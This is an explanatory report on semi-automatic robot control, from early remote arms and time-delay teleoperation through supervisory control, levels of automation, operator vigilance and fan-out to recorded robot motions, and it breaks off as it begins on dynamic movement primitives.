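# Semi-automatic robot control: from teleoperation to recorded actions and autonomous execution

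## Who decides each movement: the basic terms

A semi-automatic robot does part of a task by itself, and a person does the rest. The person may steer every movement from a distance, pick an action from a stored list, give an instruction in words, or watch and step in when something goes wrong. Bomb disposal, underwater inspection and surgery all use such robots. Since the first remote arms of the 1940s, engineers have kept changing how the work is divided between the person and the machine.

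Whether a machine counts as a robot can depend on how much it does without human control. In its robotics vocabulary, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism "with a degree of autonomy", and autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks from the machine's current state and sensing, without human intervention. A remote arm that only copies its operator's hand doesn't meet this definition, and ISO classifies it as a "robotic device". This report follows the looser everyday usage and calls such an arm a robot.

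### How an arm moves

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links with a joint between each pair. A motor at the joint turns one link against the next, or slides it. On the last link sits the end effector: the gripper, hand or tool that does the work. Each independent way in which the arm can move is a degree of freedom. That usually means one per joint, so roboticists call an arm with seven joints a seven-degree-of-freedom arm. (ISO (2025), in a draft of the vocabulary's next edition, advises against the habit and keeps the term for a body moving in space, which never has more than six.)

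A mug's pose consists of its position and its orientation, each described by three numbers. An arm therefore needs at least six joints to put the mug anywhere within reach and at any angle. With a seventh joint, the elbow can swing clear of a cupboard door while the mug stays still.

The operator thinks about the mug, but the motors take joint angles. Inverse kinematics is the calculation that turns a wanted pose of the end effector into joint angles that produce it. A flat arm with two joints is enough to show the idea. Put the shoulder at the origin, give the upper arm and the forearm the same length $L$, and call the shoulder angle $\theta_1$ and the bend of the elbow $\theta_2$. The hand is then at

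$$x = L\cos\theta_1 + L\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2), \qquad y = L\sin\theta_1 + L\sin(\theta_1+\theta_2).$$

Going from angles to position is easy. To go the other way, square both lines and add them, which leaves an equation for the elbow alone:

$$\cos\theta_2 = \frac{x^2+y^2}{2L^2} - 1.$$

If both links are 40 centimetres long and the target is 40 centimetres forward and 40 up, the right-hand side is zero, so the elbow bends by 90 degrees, in either direction. The hand reaches the same spot whether the upper arm lies flat with the forearm pointing up or stands upright with the forearm pointing forward. Software has to choose between these positions, and it typically picks the one closer to the arm's current angles. So a computer decides part of the movement even when a person steers "every movement".

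The same equation implies that when the arm is almost straight, the elbow must move very fast to move the hand outwards even slightly and steadily. The ISO draft calls this configuration a singularity and warns that the high joint speeds near it can surprise an operator.

*Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers) notes that researchers often describe a robot as a machine that can sense, plan and act. These steps form a loop in which the robot reads its sensors, something or someone chooses the next movement, the motors carry it out, and the sensors measure the result. A robot usually has several nested loops. The innermost holds each joint at its commanded angle and typically runs hundreds of times a second or more. A slower loop chooses where the hand goes next. In the simulated kitchen robot tested in *Levels of shared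 autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), the simulation ran at ten steps a second. The next loop chooses an action (grasp, lift, place) every few seconds, and the outermost chooses the task. The ways of controlling a robot differ in which of these loops include a person.

### One mug, four ways

A robot has to move a mug from a kitchen counter to a shelf in a wall cupboard and place it between two glasses. The cupboard door is open, and the operator is in another building.

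In teleoperation, the operator steers the arm from a distance with a joystick or hand controller, which sends many small commands each second, such as "hand up at 10 centimetres a second". The computer works out the joint angles and drives the motors, but makes no decisions about objects such as mugs or shelves. The robot sends back camera pictures and other sensor readings. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a paper on remotely driven ground robots, describes this feedback as all that the robot supplies in direct teleoperation.

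Teleoperation demands the operator's constant attention. *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (2019) describes an operator who has to watch and interpret the video continuously while steering round obstacles. Teleoperation also suffers from latency, the delay between an event at the robot and its display to the operator, or between a command and the movement. If the two delays add up to half a second and the mug travels at 10 centimetres a second, it will push a glass for 5 centimetres before even an instant reaction can stop it.

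Shared control combines the person's command with the computer's while the robot moves. The operator still holds the joystick and sends commands many times a second. The computer estimates where the mug is meant to go and computes its own command towards the gap between the glasses, and the arm follows a blend of the two. Suppose the operator's hand drifts left at 2 centimetres a second and the computer's command goes right at the same speed. With equal weights, the sideways motions cancel and the mug goes straight in. The operator sees the same video as before, but the arm no longer follows the hand exactly.

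The Steady Hand robot from Johns Hopkins University, the example used in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017), is a physical version for surgery. The surgeon moves the instrument, and the robot corrects for tremor by adding a counterforce proportional to the force at the tool's tip. In safeguarded teleoperation, a milder arrangement, the computer only imposes limits on the person's commands.

The computer can also take over one part of a task and leave the rest to the operator. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) tested this in a home with a real cup, using electrical signals from the operator's muscles to control the robot. Under pure teleoperation, task time fell by about 33 seconds per day of practice. With automatic alignment, it fell by about 55 seconds per day and varied less from trial to trial. Both figures are slopes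 of fitted lines and don't separate the effect of the aid from ordinary learning. The gap between the modes also depended on the task. Still, by the last day the assisted runs were shorter, with about the same workload.

In supervisory control, which grew out of work on remote arms with long signal delays, a person sets goals and watches while a computer uses sensor feedback to control the movement. To move the mug, the operator clicks on it in the camera picture and chooses "pick up", waits, then clicks on the gap and chooses "place". The whole job takes two commands, both from an action library, which is a set of named, stored robot behaviours that software can call with parameters such as a target object. "Pick up" may run an ordinary program or a movement primitive, which is a recorded movement stored as an equation so that the robot can replay it to a new goal or at a new speed. The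 computer works out the path, the grip and the joint angles. Because it reacts to the sensors locally, latency delays the next command but does not cause the robot to push the mug into a glass.

Senft, Hagenow and colleagues built an interface of this type, Drawing Board, and tested it with 18 people who had some programming experience (*Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation*, 2021). The camera sits on the robot's end effector, and the software draws markers over the objects it detects. The user attaches actions such as "move", "tighten" or "pull" to those objects and can chain several into a short plan. A controller at the robot breaks each action into smaller motions. Participants managed complex tasks with little training and preferred the system to more direct interfaces. However, the operator can use only stored actions. If the mug's handle catches on the edge of the cupboard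 and nobody has stored an action for unhooking it, the operator has no command to send.

In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), operators under supervisory control also looked less at the end effector and more at the platform where the object had to go. They were more efficient at repetitive handling, but continuous manual control was still better when the final position had to be exact. Looking at the destination makes sense for choosing goals, though it probably makes a slipping grip harder to notice.

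In autonomous execution, the robot carries out a stated task, or part of one, without commands from a person while it works. The operator sends a single instruction, such as "put the mug in the cupboard". The computer must work out which object is meant, the order of the steps, every movement, and whether the attempt worked. The movements often come from a policy, which is a function (usually a neural network) that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Engineers commonly train a policy on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person performing the task through the robot or with an instrumented device. Douglas and colleagues collected 70 demonstrations for each manipulation task, with a person steering the simulated arm by gamepad. A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. During the run, the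 person may have live video or may get nothing until a message arrives at the end.

A run can be called autonomous even if a person chose the task. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review, classed a robot that people had told to fetch food or clean as fully autonomous because it handled each action by itself.

### Movements, stored actions and words

The operator in the mug example has used three kinds of command. One is a movement command, such as "2 centimetres to the left", which requires no prior agreement about objects or their names. With movement commands, the operator can make the arm do anything it is physically able to do, including mistaken movements.

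Stored actions and their targets, such as "place, upper shelf", come from a fixed list, so software can check each command before the robot moves. In Douglas and colleagues' simulated kitchen, the system ignored a request to put the pasta on the table if the robot had not yet grasped the pasta.

Someone or something has to interpret a task given in words, such as "put the mug away", because it doesn't come from a fixed list of commands. The interpreter has to decide which mug is meant, which cupboard it belongs in, and whether a dirty one should go in the sink. A language model can translate the sentence into a list of stored actions, which a person could read before the arm moves. A vision-language-action model produces movements directly from the sentence.

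These distinctions are more dependable than the labels in the literature. Douglas and colleagues call the lowest level in their study "Assisted Teleoperation", but it combines teleoperation of the robot's base with supervisory control of its arm. Users steered the base with their eyes, and they triggered picking and placing as whole actions by imagining a movement while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain signals. The label "semi-autonomous" is just as unreliable. In the ISO draft, it describes motion that results from a program and a person's input at the same time, which is shared control. Senft and colleagues use it for a robot that runs short actions on a plan from its operator, which is supervisory control.

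### Changing mode within a task

A robot can switch modes while putting the mug in the cupboard. It might drive to the counter by itself, pick up the mug when the operator selects that action, and start to place it. The operator then sees the mug heading for a glass, uses the joystick for the last few centimetres, and hands control back so that the robot can close the door. Taking control from a robot that is acting autonomously, or correcting its movement, is called an intervention.

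*Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) tested such a switch in a telepresence robot, which gives a distant person a presence in a room. The robot drove itself until the operator pressed a button to take over. This produced similar outcomes to shared control, in which the operator's joystick input modified the robot's path. For driving, at least, it may matter little whether person and computer take turns or steer together. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) treats timing as a separate problem, which covers when assistance should start and who holds authority at each point in the task.

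A mode also includes a rule for what happens after a failure. Douglas and colleagues gave the same robot a different rule at each of three levels. At the lowest, the user had to select the object and repeat the command after every failed attempt. At the middle level, the robot retried once before it needed the user again. At the highest, it kept trying until it succeeded or time ran out. Thirty healthy adults rated the highest level best for workload, ease of use and speed, though the middle level performed as well and preserved a similar sense of control. However, the simulation favored repeated attempts because it put the arm and the object back in place after each failure, so the robot never had to recover from problems such as knocking over a mug.

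"Autonomous" therefore describes a stretch of work better than it describes a machine, though people commonly apply it to machines. In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reviewed 500 papers that used the word or a relative of it. In 238 of them it was only a label, as in "autonomous robot", with no definition stated or implied. They also object to placing robots on a single line from teleoperated to fully autonomous, which Beer and colleagues did with a ten-point scale. Such a line implies that more work for the robot means less for the person, but a swarm of drones can require a lot of work from both the drones and the person.

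### What human oversight means

In this report, human oversight means that a person sees what the robot does, understands why it does it, can stop or correct it in time, and is answerable for it. A person may meet some of these conditions and not others. The teleoperator moving the mug understands each movement because they commanded it, but half a second of latency may keep them from stopping it in time. Someone supervising an autonomous run may have a stop button that works at once but no idea why the arm is reaching for the wrong shelf. The person who typed "put the mug away" could be answerable for a broken glass without having seen the arm move. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on robots in medical care, argues that reports on a system should state who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable, because a single autonomy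 label can hide all of that.

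## Remote arms, time delay and the human supervisor, 1945–2003

### Arms for radioactive material

Remote robot arms were first built to protect people from radiation. In the late 1940s, staff at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois had to handle material too radioactive to touch, so the engineer Raymond Goertz built arms to handle it behind a shielded wall. His first arms were electrical, according to *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016). The operator used on–off switches to run the motors for the arm's axes. The arms were slow and awkward to use, partly because the operator couldn't feel what the gripper touched.

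Goertz then joined pairs of arms with gears, linkages and cables, so that a second arm behind the wall copied the one the operator held. The gripper could move in three directions and turn about three axes, and squeezing the handle closed the tongs. The linkage also worked in reverse, so when the tongs hit the bottom of a flask, the handle stopped and the operator felt the knock. However, the two arms had to have the same geometry and stay close together.

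An electrical connection removed the limit on the distance between the operator and the remote arm. Sensors read the position of the arm the operator holds, motors drive the remote arm to match, and other motors push back on the operator's hand. The first electrical and hydraulic versions date from 1954, according to Stanford University lecture notes on teleoperation. Engineers call such a system bilateral because motion and force travel both ways. The arm the operator holds is called the leader and the remote arm is called the follower, though older papers use "master" and "slave".

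In the simplest bilateral system, the two arms behave as if a spring and a damper connected their tips. If the handle is at $x_h$ and the remote tip at $x_r$, the force on the hand is

$$F = K(x_h - x_r) + B(\dot x_h - \dot x_r),$$

where $K$ is the stiffness of the spring, $B$ is the strength of the damper and a dot means velocity. Suppose $K$ is 1,000 newtons per metre and the follower has come up against a wall. If the operator pushes the handle 1 centimetre further and holds it there, the handle pushes back with 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. A camera picture would show almost nothing at that moment. This is the main benefit of force feedback: a person can feel that a lid has jammed or that a glass is about to crack before there is anything to see.

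The operator of this system also feels the follower's own friction and inertia, which can mask light contact. Niemeyer and colleagues describe an alternative that puts a force sensor at the follower's tip and sends back only its reading. Contact feels much clearer, but the system is less stable because a small movement against a stiff object produces a large force.

### Why a delayed force can shake the arm

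Now suppose that signals take half a second in each direction, and that the operator moves the handle at 5 centimetres a second towards a wall they can't see. The follower touches the wall half a second after the handle passes the wall's position, and the operator feels the touch half a second after that. By then the handle has gone 5 centimetres too far. The commands for those 5 centimetres have already been sent, so with the same stiffness as before, the follower will press on the wall with up to 50 newtons. Half a second later that force reaches the operator's hand and throws the handle back, and the follower then jumps away from the wall.

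In *Telerobotic system*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) patent, Slotine and Niemeyer describe how this exchange quickly grows into oscillations that make the arm unusable. They put the limit for unnoticed delay at about a tenth of a second, roughly a person's reaction time.

Delayed pictures are less dangerous than delayed force feedback. Penin and Matsumoto (2002) point out in *Teleoperation With Time Delay* that an operator can ignore an old picture but not a force on the hand. The force moves the hand, and the system sends that movement to the robot as a new command.

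Feedback normally reduces an error, but if it arrives half a cycle late, it pushes in the same direction as the error and the swing grows. With a total delay of one second, this happens to movements that repeat every two seconds. Engineers can keep the arm stable by making the controller respond weakly to movements that fast or faster, but this makes the arm sluggish.

The energy for these oscillations has to come from somewhere. Suppose the follower presses on an ordinary spring of stiffness $k$ and the operator moves the handle back and forth as $x_h = A\sin\omega t$. With no delay, the hand puts energy into the spring on the way in and gets all of it back on the way out. With a round-trip delay $\tau$, the hand feels the force $kA\sin\omega(t-\tau)$. Over one cycle, the work that the handle does on the hand is then

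$$W = \pi k A^2 \sin\omega\tau.$$

For a spring of 500 newtons per metre, a movement of 1 centimetre either way every two seconds and a delay of half a second, $W$ is about 0.16 joules, enough to lift 160 grams by 10 centimetres. The hand receives this energy in every cycle. A real spring can't keep supplying energy like this. The energy comes from the motors, which are carrying out delayed commands.

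### Sending waves instead of forces

Anderson and Spong (1989), in *Bilateral Control of Teleoperators with Time Delay*, traced the instability to the communication link. *Passivity-based PI control of first-order systems with I/O communication delays* (2015) explains that their remedy imitates an electrical transmission line. An ideal line delays signals but neither creates nor loses energy. Computers at both ends of the robot's link transform the signals so that the link behaves the same way.

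The argument depends on passivity. A system is passive if nobody can ever take more energy out of it than they have put in plus what it held at the start:

$$\int_0^t P_{\text{in}}(s)\,ds \;\ge\; -E(0).$$

Here $P_{\text{in}}$ is the power flowing in and $E(0)$ is the initial stored energy. Two connected passive systems form another passive system, and a feedback loop made of passive systems is stable. So the designer doesn't need a model of what the robot touches, as long as it is passive. A wall, a spring or a mug is passive because it has no motor, and a human hand generally interacts stably with a passive device. If the arms and their controllers are passive too, the communication link is the only part that still has to be made passive.

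Niemeyer and Slotine (1991), in *Stable adaptive teleoperation*, turned this into a recipe using what they called wave variables. Instead of sending velocity one way and force the other, each side sends a mixture of the two:

$$u = \frac{b\dot x + F}{\sqrt{2b}}, \qquad v = \frac{b\dot x - F}{\sqrt{2b}}.$$

The wave $u$ travels from the operator to the robot and $v$ travels back. The constant $b$, the wave impedance, sets how much force counts against velocity. Squaring and subtracting gives

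$$\tfrac12 u^2 - \tfrac12 v^2 = \dot x F,$$

and the right-hand side is mechanical power. The power at each end is therefore the difference between two quantities that can't be negative, one for each direction of travel.

At the robot, the computer receives $u$ as it was a time $T$ earlier, measures the local force $F_r$ and solves for the velocity it should command. At the operator's end, another computer receives the old $v$ and solves for the force on the hand:

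$$\dot x_r = \frac{\sqrt{2b}\,u_r - F_r}{b}, \qquad F_h = b\dot x_h - \sqrt{2b}\,v_h.$$

To check that the link is passive, add up all the power that enters it at both ends. If the link starts empty and the delay is constant, everything cancels except the waves still in transit:

$$E_{\text{link}}(t) = \tfrac12\int_{t-T}^{t}\left(u_h^2(s) + v_r^2(s)\right)ds \;\ge\; 0.$$

The stored energy is nonnegative for every value of $T$, because a late wave delivers only the energy its sender put into it.

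This guarantee comes with a loss of feel for the operator. Until a wave comes back, $v_h$ is zero and the handle resists with a force of $b\dot x_h$, like a spoon in syrup. With $b$ at 20 newton-seconds per metre and the hand moving at 10 centimetres a second, that drag is 2 newtons. A smaller $b$ lets the hand move more freely but weakens the feel of contact, so Niemeyer and colleagues suggest that the operator would ideally turn $b$ down in open space and up just before contact. Waves can also bounce between the two ends, so the operator may mistake an echo of their own movement for an object. Designers suppress the echoes by matching the arms' controllers to $b$.

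Stability alone did not make long delays workable, because a stable arm can still be too slow to be worth using. Penin and Matsumoto rate Anderson and Spong's scheme as good with a delay of 200 milliseconds and very bad with 2 seconds. They also report a 1993 comparison in which operators took 50 per cent longer with passive controllers than with ordinary ones and pressed about as hard on the environment. The passive systems performed too poorly for the experimenters to run trials with delays above one second.

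The proof also needs $T$ to stay constant, which it doesn't on the internet. Lozano, Chopra and Spong, in *Passivation of Force Reflecting Bilateral Teleoperators with Time Varying Delay*, show that the link creates energy while the delay is growing. If the delay grows by 0.2 seconds every second, one second of signal takes 1.25 seconds to arrive, and the stretched wave delivers 25 per cent more energy than its sender put in. Their remedy is to multiply the arriving wave by a factor $f$ with

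$$f^2 \le 1 - \frac{dT}{dt}.$$

In this example $f$ can be at most 0.89. Penin and Matsumoto also describe a cruder solution, which makes the delay constant again by holding back every message until its delay is close to that of the slowest message. Variable delay is still a problem. *Beyond Wave Variables* (2025) lists constant delays, and often linear dynamics, among the simplifying assumptions of the traditional wave-variable design.

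### Move and wait

Almost thirty years before the wave equations, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan at MIT studied delay without force feedback. Ferrell ran the first experiments in 1962. *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) reported how delay affected a simple task, in which the operator had to grasp a small block with a gripper that could move in two directions. The delay was 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. Operators could see the gripper clearly but not the control in their hand.

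The operators made a movement, stopped, and waited to see where the gripper ended up before making the next one, rather than steering continuously. This strategy, known as "move and wait", avoids oscillation because operators correct an error only after they can see its full size. According to Penin and Matsumoto, a delay of only 0.3 seconds was enough to break hand-eye coordination during continuous control in the group's other experiments.

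Move and wait also makes the cost of delay predictable. In simplified form, the completion time is

$$t = t_0 + N(t_r + t_d),$$

where $t_0$ is the time for the same task without delay, $N$ is the number of movements that need a wait, $t_r$ is the operator's reaction time (Sheridan and Ferrell used 0.2 seconds) and $t_d$ is the delay. Both $t_0$ and $N$ depend on the difficulty of the task and not on the delay. An engineer could therefore measure an operator in an ordinary laboratory and estimate how long the same job would take over a slow link. Ferrell (1964), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, made the subject his doctoral thesis.

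Take an arm on the Moon. Light needs about 1.3 seconds each way, and Penin and Matsumoto give 3 seconds for the full cycle. Suppose that placing a sample in a box takes 20 seconds without delay and needs eight separate corrections. On the Moon it takes

$$20 + 8 \times (0.2 + 3) = 45.6 \text{ seconds},$$

and the operator spends more than half of that time waiting. If a tighter box calls for sixteen corrections, the waiting alone comes to 51 seconds. With a round trip of 20 minutes, which is realistic for Mars, eight corrections would mean two hours and 40 minutes of waiting.

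Later tests extended the result to more realistic arms. Three people used an arm with six degrees of freedom over a delay of 3.5 seconds, and the total time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. Precise positioning took up a larger share of the total than it did without delay. In a simulation of work in space, operators gave up continuous control once the delay reached a quarter of a second. They took longer as the delay grew, but they aligned the parts just as accurately. Delay therefore mostly adds time, as long as nothing else in the scene moves while the operator waits, as a drifting satellite or a slipping rock would.

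### From waiting to supervising

The signal delay has a lower limit, but the operator can wait fewer times. In the Moon example, the operator waits eight times because every correction has to go through Earth. If a computer on the Moon can sense the edge of the box and make the corrections itself, the operator needs to send only two commands, "pick up the sample" and "put it in the box", and waits 6.4 seconds instead of 25.6.

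Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed this arrangement in *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*. They modelled it on a manager who gives staff general directions and gets summaries back. Of the nested loops described earlier, the fast loop between sensing and movement stays at the robot, and only the slow loop of choosing goals crosses the delay. The robot therefore needs sensors and some ability to react. It can't just replay stored movements, as factory arms of the 1960s could, because the rock or valve may not be exactly where it was last time.

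An operator who steers by move and wait sees the result of each small step before taking the next. A supervisor gives up that check and learns about a bad grasp only when the signal arrives, by which time the robot may have started lifting. The robot therefore has to detect some of its own failures.

Engineers developed the predictive display as an intermediate step between hand steering and full supervision. The operator moves a simulated arm that responds at once, and the real arm repeats the movement seconds later. Penin and Matsumoto consider such a display necessary for delays of 5 to 7 seconds, which were typical for robots in Earth orbit at the time because relay stations and computers added to the signal's travel time. If the simulation shows a box a centimetre away from its real position, the real arm may miss the box or ram it. An accurate simulation creates a different problem,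 known as the Roseborough dilemma. If the model is nearly perfect, the engineers could program the whole task and wouldn't need an operator.

In practice the models helped operators but were not good enough to replace them. In 1993 the German experiment ROTEX flew a robot arm on the Space Shuttle Columbia. Signals took 6 to 7 seconds to make the round trip, which ruled out force feedback. Operators on the ground tested and adjusted tasks in a simulation before sending them up, and the arm used its own sensors to handle small differences between the simulation and the real scene. A later German arm on the International Space Station had a direct radio link with a delay of about 20 milliseconds, and its operators got detailed force feedback. How much of the work the robot had to do alone depended more on delay than on distance. Human operators are still needed, and *Robotic teleoperation in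 hazardous environments*, a 2026 review, describes fully autonomous execution as still difficult in unstructured, safety-critical places.

### Ten levels and four functions

Once a computer could do part of the job, engineers needed a way to say how much. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) offered one in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Underwater vehicles have their own delay problem, because sound in seawater covers only about 1.5 kilometres a second. A robot 3 kilometres away on an acoustic link takes longer to answer than one on the Moon. Their scale has ten levels:

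1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
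7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides that the person should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

The important change for oversight comes between levels 5 and 6. If the person looks away, the robot does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Signal delay makes this difference matter more. If a robot on the Moon announces an action and waits 5 seconds for a veto, the signals take 3 of those seconds to travel to Earth and back. The operator has 2 seconds to read the message, judge it and press a button, which is too short to count as "plenty of time".

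Sheridan later helped revise the idea of a single scale. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a computer can take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Each function can have its own level. The original scale mostly describes deciding and acting, so it is of little use in designing a computer that filters what the operator sees.

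Suppose two robots put mugs away. The first finds every mug in the camera picture and marks which ones are clean, but a person chooses where each goes and steers the arm. The second shows a raw picture and lets the person choose a mug and a shelf, then moves the arm by itself. They fail in different ways, though both could reasonably be called "half automated". If the first robot marks a dirty mug as clean, the operator may never think to check. If the second robot's grip slips, an attentive operator will probably see it. An operator can't tell from a single number for the level of automation which of these mistakes to prepare for. Kim and colleagues' objection to ranking robots on a single scale, described earlier, continues this argument.

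### Why watching turned out to be hard

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied operators of industrial plants, disputed the assumption that watching a machine under supervisory control takes less effort than steering it.

Her starting point was that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including those too difficult for the designers. Two of these tasks, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, are especially awkward.

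Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance that found even a motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. The supervisor may also not know enough to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, since designers install it because it makes better or faster decisions than a person.

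Taking over is also hard, because manual skill fades without practice and good automation removes the practice. An experienced operator who has only watched for years may be a beginner again when the computer stops. The operator also lacks a current sense of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do this. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the operator takes over only when the fault has become too large for the controller to handle. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

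Bainbridge argued from industrial experience and earlier psychology. Endsley and Kiris (1995) directly tested the claim about taking over from automation in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions for a car trip under five conditions. In one, they decided without help. In the other four, they used an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. Depending on the condition, the program only gave advice, acted after the person agreed, acted unless the person objected, or decided everything. The program then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves.

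The experimenters measured how long people took to decide after the failure, and their situation awareness, meaning how well they perceived what was going on, understood it and could predict what would come next. People with low awareness took longer to decide. The loss of awareness depended on how much control they had had beforehand, which suggests that keeping people involved in decisions protects their ability to take over.

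Endsley and Kiris considered a shift from active to passive processing the most likely cause. Someone watching a program choose a route can see the same map as someone choosing it themselves, but doesn't have to work out why that route is better than the others. A robot interface that shows a better picture therefore won't necessarily fix the problem. However, the experiment did not involve a moving robot, and a slower choice of route is a much milder failure than a dropped load.

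*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* then reported a broader test, in which thirty people worked on a simulated control task at various levels of automation and the automation failed several times. Automating the job of carrying out actions helped most while everything worked, but people who had been removed from that part recovered less well after a failure. Together, the two experiments present designers with a trade-off, because handing movement to the robot makes supervision efficient but leaves the supervisor less able to take over when the robot fails.

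### How many robots one person can handle

A robot that can work for several seconds without a signal from Earth can also work while its operator attends to another robot. Olsen and Goodrich drew this parallel in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) and turned it into a formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once.

The formula needs two times. Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns away. A robot told to drive north may make good progress until it reaches a tree, for instance, and then stop. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long the operator needs to get the robot going again. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort", since much of it is thinking and a stopwatch can't easily measure it.) Each robot takes up a fraction $IT/(NT+IT)$ of the operator's attention, and fan-out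 is the inverse of that fraction:

$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT}.$$

Under direct teleoperation the neglect time is close to zero, so fan-out is about one. Suppose instead that a kitchen robot puts mugs away for 90 seconds before it needs help, and that each rescue takes 30 seconds. Then

$$FO = \frac{90 + 30}{30} = 4.$$

One person can run four such robots by helping each in turn, but has no free time. Halving the rescue time to 15 seconds raises the fan-out to seven, as does doubling the neglect time to 180 seconds.

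Neglect time is only partly objective. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Users who distrust a robot step in sooner, which reduces the neglect time measured in actual use. More autonomy can also be counterproductive if the instructions are harder to write than the movements are to steer.

Interaction time also increases with the number of robots. The operator has to find the robot that needs help, understand its situation, plan a way out and express the plan as a command. The first two steps take longer in a larger group. Understanding the situation takes especially long when software picks the robot and the operator doesn't know why, and Olsen and Goodrich think this step probably limits fan-out the most. The rescue time measured with one robot therefore underestimates the time needed with four.

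Experimenters can estimate the real figure by adding robots until performance stops improving and solving the formula for $IT$. If the kitchen team levels off at three robots instead of four, then

$$IT = \frac{NT}{FO - 1} = \frac{90}{2} = 45 \text{ seconds}.$$

The extra 15 seconds may have been spent switching between robots, provided there were enough mugs to keep everyone busy. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* later reworked the equation around activity time, which is how long a robot stays active after an instruction, and showed how to measure it.

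The formula also assumes that robots don't need help at the same moment. One operator can just keep up with four kitchen robots if their requests arrive 30 seconds apart. But if each robot needs help a quarter of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once about 26 per cent of the time, and a queue would make this worse. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state a related assumption in their work on robot teams, that the robots perform independent tasks. In a real kitchen, a new kind of mug or a dropped network connection could stop all four at once. The operator would reach the last robot after 90 seconds, which is harmless if it is standing still but too late if it is holding something that is slipping.

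## Recorded motions and action libraries, 1961–2018

Recording a robot's movements beforehand is the oldest alternative to controlling them by hand in real time. It lets the operator attend to something else while the robot works.

### Teach and playback

General Motors put the first Unimate to work in 1961, according to The Henry Ford's *Model of a Unimate Industrial Robot Working with a Punch Press*, a museum page that calls the Unimate the world's first industrial robot. It dropped red-hot door handles, gearshift knobs and other car parts into pools of cooling liquid, according to the trade magazine Assembly. AMT, a trade body for manufacturing technology, explains that a worker programmed the robot by setting switches, timers and motion controls at each position of the arm, and that a simple memory saved the settings. The memory was a magnetic drum, and the programming took about an hour.

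Later factory arms came with a teach pendant, a handheld box with buttons that move the joints. The programmer steers the arm to each position and presses a button to store it. This produces a list in which each entry holds one angle per joint, a speed, and perhaps an instruction to close the gripper or wait for another machine. On replay, the controller fills in the angles between entries, and the motors follow them. The controller uses sensors in the joints to correct errors in the angles, but it can't correct for a part that is out of position, because the list contains no information about the part.

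If the flat two-joint arm with 40-centimetre links learned to grip a door handle 40 centimetres forward and 40 up, its recorded joint angles would be 0 and 90 degrees. If the handle is now 5 centimetres further forward, the correct angles are about 0.5 and 82 degrees. The arm still goes to 0 and 90, misses the handle and moves its empty gripper to the cooling bath. Adding the same correction to every entry in the list wouldn't help, because a given change of angle moves the hand differently at each point on the path. Factories avoid the problem by clamping parts in place. A home robot that replays a recorded pull on an oven door depends just as much on its position relative to the door.

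In teach and playback, a person judges the scene once, when they record the motion. Someone nearby can stop the arm during a replay, but to correct the motion they have to teach it again.

Current tools still record and replay motions. LeRobot is open-source robot software from the company Hugging Face. Its tutorial, *Imitation Learning on Real-World Robots*, shows how to steer a follower arm with a leader arm and record an "episode", which lasts 60 seconds by default. If the person fumbles, they can press the left arrow key to cancel the episode and record it again. Each dataset combines synchronized video with the robot's states and actions, according to the *LeRobot documentation*. A replay command makes the arm repeat an episode, and the tutorial's example of this command lists no camera. The tutorial recommends replay for testing whether a robot repeats its actions reliably and whether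 they transfer to another robot of the same model. For the task itself, the tutorial trains a policy on the episodes.

### Storing a movement as an equation

Software can adapt a recorded motion to a new target if it stores the motion as something other than a list of joint angles. From 2002 onwards, Ijspeert, Nakanishi and colleagues published early versions of one such method, which roboticists usually call a dynamic movement primitive, and they gave a full account of it in *Dynamical Movement Primitives* (2013). The method combines an imaginary spring that pulls the hand to the goal with a learned push that shapes the movement on the way.

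For one degree of freedom, let $y$ be the planned position and $g$ the goal. The spring equation is

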